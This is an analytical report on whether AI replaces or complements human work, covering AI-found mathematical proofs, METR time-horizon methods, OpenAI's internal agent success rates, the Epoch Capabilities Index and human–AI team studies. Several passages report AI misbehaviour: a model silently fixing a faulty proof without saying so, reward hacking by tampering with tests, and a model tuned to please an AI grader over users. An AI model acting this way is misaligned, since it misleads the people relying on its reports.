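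Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. They describe the human brain and body as a complex system whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings and keeps taking new forms. They argue that no equations can model such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce it. They think machine learning doesn't solve this problem because it works only if future cases resemble the training data.

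The weak step in this argument is the idea that matching human performance requires a model of the human brain. AlphaZero plays chess better than any grandmaster without simulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also devoted a chapter to arguing that machines would not master human language, a claim that is hard to defend now unless "master" means something that performance can't show. Their better point is that a system trained on the past may fail when conditions change, such as when a market behaves in a new way. People fail then too, so the comparison depends on whether people or machines adapt faster.

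### Research mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions, which the keeper of the problem list had missed. This fast search through a lot of text was useful, and it is the kind of work that the argument attributes to AI.

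Results over the following year were very different. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In between, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. OpenAI also financed the original benchmark and had access to nearly all its questions, so a problem that nobody has solved is a better test.

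#### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth external force.

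OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents running at once found the argument about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When another group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other work and gave them that solution. The staff also used software to pass useful ideas between groups. People therefore made important decisions about where to look, but on OpenAI's account the agents produced the mathematics.

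GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A language model may produce a false proof that sounds convincing, but the kernel should reject it. The kernel can't determine whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted, so somebody has to check the statement separately.

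Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful check doesn't cover the accompanying paper either. They gave Astra a faulty proof about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version, and the model repaired the error without saying so and returned a correct proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result requires five. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check can't show it to be right.

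Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's proof but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. They also said people had already been closing in on a solution.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the release covers about 9% of them, some only with partial solutions. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others and had published about half the results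 without full verification. Many of the proofs do have Lean versions, but nobody yet knows how many of the 722 manuscripts make correct claims.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely connected to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays close to a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262.

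Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the basis for the certification. Mathlib already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

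Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the results came from the checking programs. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but Sutherland notes that this covers only a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

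The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay doesn't suggest a flaw in the proof.

Alpöge's share of the work is less certain than the theorem's truth. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes at length from his announcement. He had been planning to attack the problem since his student days, and he steered the work toward the right setting. Claude then supplied what he considers the most surprising step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and "far outpaced" him near the end. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November.

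An employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published this account the day after its shares began trading, and no outsider has confirmed the division of labour. Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis earlier, in August, although Anthropic says that attempt led to a smaller result about the function's zeros. Alpöge's guidance may explain the different outcome, but so may a stronger model or more computing time. He didn't identify the version of Claude in his announcement.

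### Does mathematics refute the argument?

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so developers can use reinforcement learning on it, much as AlphaZero trained on its own games. Neither company has published enough about its training to show how far it did this. Still, every result above is consistent with the view that AI excels wherever a computer can recognise success. The unclear explanations in both famous proofs also fit this view, since nobody has a way to score clarity automatically. Alpöge had a written version of the Riemann proof that ran to more than 250,000 pages, but decided it was too unreadable to post.

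But quick scoring doesn't fully explain how the systems found the proofs. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't score a promising idea that may take weeks to work out. According to OpenAI, the agents had found the argument before it was translated into Lean. Until then, they had to choose between unfinished approaches without a reliable score, which is the kind of judgement that proponents of the data-and-speed view attribute only to people.

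"Data and speed" also does not describe the achievement well. The training data contained a great deal of relevant mathematics but no solution to copy. Speed and the number of agents helped. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. But that work would have achieved nothing if the agents had not had a reasonable idea of what to try.

Mathematicians don't yet know whether Claude's proof contains new theory. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Oxford's Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis used many familiar ideas, while Claude's seemed to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to separate conceptual advances from existing techniques. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math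 riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines. The answer may therefore come sooner than the proof's length suggests. If mathematicians find new theory in it, it will be much harder to claim that AI only searches and recombines.

The results already refute the argument that AI is limited to processing large data sets and solving routine problems fast. AI may still be limited to checkable work, but the range of such work can grow. Most research mathematics could not be checked automatically until people spent years building Lean and Mathlib, and people in other fields may find ways to make more of their own work checkable.

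## How AI fares on checkable and on open-ended tasks

Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier than most other work. A computer can test whether a program gives the right output, but a person has to judge whether it is easy to maintain or worth writing. Some researchers test AI on software problems that a computer can mark, while others study the everyday assignments that employees of AI companies give to agents. AI looks far more capable on the test problems than on the assignments, and much of the disagreement about the breadth of its abilities is about what explains this gap.

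### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. A score of 70% on a set of coding problems means little to someone who hasn't seen them, but many people have some idea of what a programmer can do in four hours.

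METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group times people on the tasks it gives AI. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

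The AI then attempts every task several times. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes about 230 tasks in 80 families, typically with eight attempts at each task, each scored as a pass or fail. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of about 1.39, while a 50% chance gives odds of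 1 and log-odds of 0. The curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling. For a task that takes a person t hours, the formula is:

log-odds of success = 0.6 × log₂(16 / t)

| Length of task for a person | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 77% |
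| 8 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 64 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

An 80% success rate requires the log-odds of success to rise from 0 to 1.39. Each halving of task length adds 0.6, so this takes about 2.3 halvings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 3.2 hours. The same formula puts the 99% horizon at just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But an employer who can't check the work may need 99% reliability, and the headline figure of 16 hours is little help to them because it is for 50% success.

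"Time horizon" doesn't refer to how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many small tasks also don't count as one long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

AI's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which researchers call jaggedness. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it then credited with a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and got mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI, even among software tasks.

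### How far to trust the horizons

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 90-fold increase in less than three years. On these figures growth has sped up, with the horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

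The individual estimates are much less certain than the growth. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Changing the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimates are especially weak for long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. On its current results page, METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

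Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, underestimated how quickly models would solve the long tasks used to test them. In mid-January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She gives more weight to the results on the 19 software engineering tasks in the test set that were longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

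Cotra also doubts that the measure will still make sense for very long projects. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the last. But a team can split a year's work into parts, write down how they fit together and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably handle 80 hours of work might be able to contribute to projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that no written plan captures.

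An independent reanalysis supports the growth rate of METR's time horizons more than their absolute length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because it made the tasks look harder for people. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the growth rate too.

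In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes the more basic objection that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. He points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no other agents are there to help or compete, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks have severe consequences for a mistake.

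The sample can't explain the trend, since an error of a factor of two or three is small compared with a 90-fold rise. The tasks' lack of realism is harder to answer. METR accepts that its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, without the background knowledge of someone already on the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Code can pass its tests and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI could have a horizon of ten hours in software and only a few minutes elsewhere.

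### METR's update of November 2026

METR returned to both problems on 20 November 2026 with an update on public models' abilities in areas relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

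The doubling time is now reportedly 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by about ten each year. This falls between METR's January estimates, which correspond to 2.9 months since 2024 and 4.3 months since 2023. The similar rate suggests that the earlier growth was not peculiar to the old tasks. Because the tasks have changed, a difference of a few weeks doesn't show that progress has slowed or sped up.

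Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Nobody can score such a design by running a program, because a good test has to measure the intended ability, leave no easy way to cheat and distinguish strong models from weak ones, and its faults may appear only after other people have used it. In another task, models were worse than people at rating the quality of philosophical arguments.

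Newsroom America also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the claim that none of the designs was useful if the bar is minimally acceptable work and METR's researchers would want more than that before using a test. In that case, models have gone from poor to passable in a year without producing anything an expert would adopt. That is real progress, but it doesn't yield a doubling time to compare with the one for software.

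METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Expert judgements are slow to collect, and judges may disagree or become stricter as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

### Assignments inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks OpenAI's own researchers give them without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

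Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures from August to October for some broader categories.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
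| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Monitoring a training run means watching for signs of trouble while a model trains. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Ease of checking does not fully explain the results in this table. Agents succeed least often at inference code, even though engineers can test it automatically by comparing its output with that of a slower version and measuring its speed. Agents do well at communication, although nobody can test a written explanation that way. The standard for success may be lower there, since a clumsy summary can still be usable while a small fault in serving code can stop a product from working. Inference code also has to fit a large body of existing software and specialised hardware. Success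 seems to depend on how much an agent must know about its surroundings and how much damage a small mistake does, as well as on whether a computer can check the result.

TechRadar lists research judgement, experiment planning and software quality among the remaining weaknesses of AI agents. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a researcher considerable effort to find and fix, in which case the agent may save no time.

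OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. OpenAI sells these agents, and the trade-offs were hypothetical. But the answers are plausible even if agents succeed less than half the time, because a failed attempt may take only a few minutes of the researcher's time, while a successful one can save an afternoon.

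The same unevenness appears in judgements of individual models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one experienced user's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. It fits what we would expect if the grader's preferences differ from the user's, since reinforcement learning would then improve the model's scores more than its usefulness.

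### Naam's case against the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI's performance on real work lags far behind benchmark trends. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, he estimates the length of task at which agents should succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length by a factor of more than 100.

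Naam argues that benchmark designers leave out the messier parts of real work because they need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. He doesn't accuse them of bad faith, and he notes that METR has been trying to correct this. More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

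In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania, who sees AI as a normal technology, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic. The critic had told him that METR's time horizons and other measures were growing exponentially and pointed to very short timelines.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's estimates refer to employees who know it well. Naam says that an expert could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and he acknowledges that *AI 2027* predicted a difference. If the full factor of ten applied, his gap would shrink from 33 to about three for OpenAI and from 41 to about four for Google.

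Extrapolation may explain another part of the gap. Naam's benchmark figures are predictions of what METR would find for current models, calculated from their scores on other tests. But the 80% horizon he cites for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was four hours. That is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI, so extrapolation can't account for most of the gap.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows that the choice of 80% also has a large effect. The calculation uses typical lengths of about three hours for the two-to-four-hour group and about six hours for the four-to-eight-hour group, then fits the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

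| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reports. The 80% horizon barely grows. So Naam is right that progress looks slow at 80%, but someone who preferred the 50% figure could call it rapid.

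The 80% figures depend on extrapolating the curve well beyond the two groups of tasks, and small changes in the data alter them a lot. If October's figure were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to about ten. Naam had more detailed data than this calculation uses, but any estimate of a high-reliability horizon from messy records will have some of the same weakness.

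The two horizons can diverge because some failures have little to do with a task's length. An agent may misunderstand a vague request or lack access to a file whether the job takes ten minutes or ten hours. If 15% of assignments were impossible as given, the agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. Naam adjusts for this problem, but nobody knows exactly how many assignments it affects. OpenAI's published rates also don't include a comparison with a human colleague who received the same instructions and couldn't ask questions.

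The assignments may also have become harder. As agents improve, researchers tend to give them work they would previously have done themselves, including jobs that are hard for their length. Success rates could then rise slowly even if the agents were improving fast. But researchers could also have learned which jobs suit agents and how to describe them, which would make the improvement look too large. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids both problems, which is a good reason to keep using it even though the tasks lack realism.

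These objections narrow the gap Naam describes but don't close it. His evidence is strong evidence that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do ten hours of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam's extrapolation relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. A simple average wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and 60% on a hard one may mean more than 95% on an easy one. Epoch's method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and assumes:

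expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, for example, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 140 should score 27%. If the model with 160 scores 27% on a second benchmark with the same slope, the second benchmark has a difficulty of 170. Models tested on both benchmarks link them, so Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

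According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the index should rise by about 15 points a year. This rule is based on the models that METR has tested and may not hold for stronger ones. Researchers also use the index to study whether AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that assessment.

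The index is relevant to how broad AI's abilities are because one number per model can summarise the scores well only if they rise and fall together. A model's results in programming would then help predict its results in geography or physics. More than a century ago, psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people: those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They called the common element general intelligence. On the replacement view, rising scores on different kinds of benchmarks are a sign that something general is improving in AI too.

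But scores could also rise together because developers work on many subjects at once. A company that trains its new model on more programming, physics and geography will improve all three scores, even if training in one subject doesn't help with the others. A stronger test would be to train a model only on mathematics and see whether its legal reasoning improves. Comparing models released at about the same time would also help, since it would exclude the general rise in scores from year to year.

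The benchmarks also all need an answer that someone can score. Many different benchmarks can show that AI does well across a broad range of checkable tasks, but not how it does on work that no benchmark covers. The index's formula also assumes that a ten-point gain means the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and another formula could fit the same scores while making progress look faster or slower. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for showing how much closer each one is to doing a person's job.

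### What each view predicts about the gap

People who expect AI to replace humans see the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks as mainly a delay. They expect better models to misread fewer instructions, companies to give them the background knowledge that employees have, and training to make more use of expert judgement where automatic scores are missing. If real work advanced at the same pace as the benchmarks, Naam's 33-fold gap would amount to a lag of about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. AI-designed tests have improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar, which fits this view.

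The complement view implies that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks will last and may grow, because training keeps improving AI at whatever a computer can score and helps less with everything else. The slow growth of the 80% horizon in Naam's data fits this view. The high success rate for communication and the low one for inference code don't fit it, at least if ease of checking is supposed to matter most. A defender could argue instead that AI lacks the knowledge people pick up on the job, but companies can try to supply that by recording more of what their employees know.

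A growing gap between METR's and OpenAI's horizons wouldn't by itself refute the replacement view. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's 50% horizon doubles every five, the ratio between them almost doubles each year, but OpenAI's would still grow from 2.2 hours to a 40-hour working week in about 21 months. At 80% success, the calculated horizon grew from 13 to 16 minutes, and at that rate it would take more than 11 years to reach 40 hours. Neither extrapolation deserves much confidence, since each starts from a handful of success rates at one company. But the difference between them shows that the timing of replacement could depend heavily on how reliable AI must be before people stop supervising it.

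The clearest test of the two views would be to have people and AI attempt the same set of open-ended tasks every year, with experts rating the results without knowing who produced them. If the replacement view is right, AI's ratings should pass those of skilled people within a few years of AI outperforming them on checkable tasks of similar length. If the complement view is right, AI's ratings should level off below those of skilled people, even as time horizons keep doubling.

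## Whether a person improves on what AI does alone

Even where AI outperforms people, a person working with it might do better than the AI alone. The claim that AI complements people can mean that the two together do better than the person alone, which researchers call augmentation, or better than either alone, which they call synergy. The difference matters to an employer because someone who copied every answer from a better AI would show augmentation but add nothing to what the AI does alone.

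*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The same experimenters ran a second test with bird photographs, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

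A rough calculation shows where the two tests differ. It assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and that the pair is always right when both are right and always wrong when both are wrong. The result then depends on the cases where only one is right.

| | Hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which exactly one partner is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those the pair would get right by always following the stronger partner | 69% | 61% |
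| Share the pair got right | 60% | 86% |

With the hotel reviews, people often misjudged whether to trust themselves or the AI, and would have done better by always following the AI. They were good at making that choice with the birds.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and her colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed the citations to and from the ones they included. An experiment qualified only if it measured the person alone, the AI alone and both together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the differences. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions or measured performance in several ways.

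Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. J corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate effects. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants split between two groups, or 0.98 for 40 participants, so it changes little. If people alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means pairs average about 66.4. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average pair does better than about 74% of people working alone.

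Vaccaro and colleagues found this augmentation on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. However, the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

| Pair compared with the better partner alone | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
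| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. Examples in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) include recognising deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. In the creative tasks, people produced open-ended work such as text or images. Human-AI pairs did significantly better at creative tasks than at decisions. However, the confidence interval for creative tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, includes zero, so the experiments don't establish that pairs had any synergy there.

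The gap between the last two rows is much larger. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI. Results varied widely around the averages. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the pairs, because the better of two measured scores may be partly due to luck. This matters most when the partners are about equally good, so it can't explain large losses where the AI was far ahead.

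### Newer systems

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, covers generative AI, which produces text and images, and draws on an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the deficit to −0.20.

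The intervals overlap too much to show that the deficit has grown since 2024. The estimate comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, while 451 experiments compared pairs with people alone. Most researchers in this field therefore still don't run the test that would show an employer whether the person is needed. The automated method could have introduced errors. A checking agent built on another company's model family agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. They required peer review, so the results lag behind the newest models.

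In the newer studies, pairs of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive.

AI explanations may help only people who can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the earlier experiments, links explanations to synergy when participants found out whether their answers were right, and to losses when they didn't. Without that feedback, people can't easily tell a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer from an explanation of a right one. If this tentative result holds, short experiments without feedback underestimate what experienced human–AI pairs can do.

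### Chess teams

Chess offers the longest record of how a partnership between a person and a machine changes as the machine improves. After Deep Blue defeated him, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine. Freestyle chess went further by allowing teams to use any combination of people and programs. Players called these teams centaurs, and they competed in eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

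Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in these events. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan found a less clear advantage in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the moves Stockfish rated best, but they came out slightly behind the engines on two measures of average error.

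The people in these teams rarely out-calculated the engine. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen lists other ways they helped. They could notice where two engines differed and have both search deeper, stop an engine from wasting time on an obvious move, or set a trap in an opening the opponent's engine was known to play. Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as a model for future work, but by 2013 he saw signs that the teams' advantage over engines alone was ending. Some players on a chess forum thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move.

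The date isn't certain. In April 2014 Intagrand, the team of freestyle veteran Anson Williams, won a tournament at about that speed with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But entrants could let an engine play alone in any round, so the win doesn't prove that the people were still helping.

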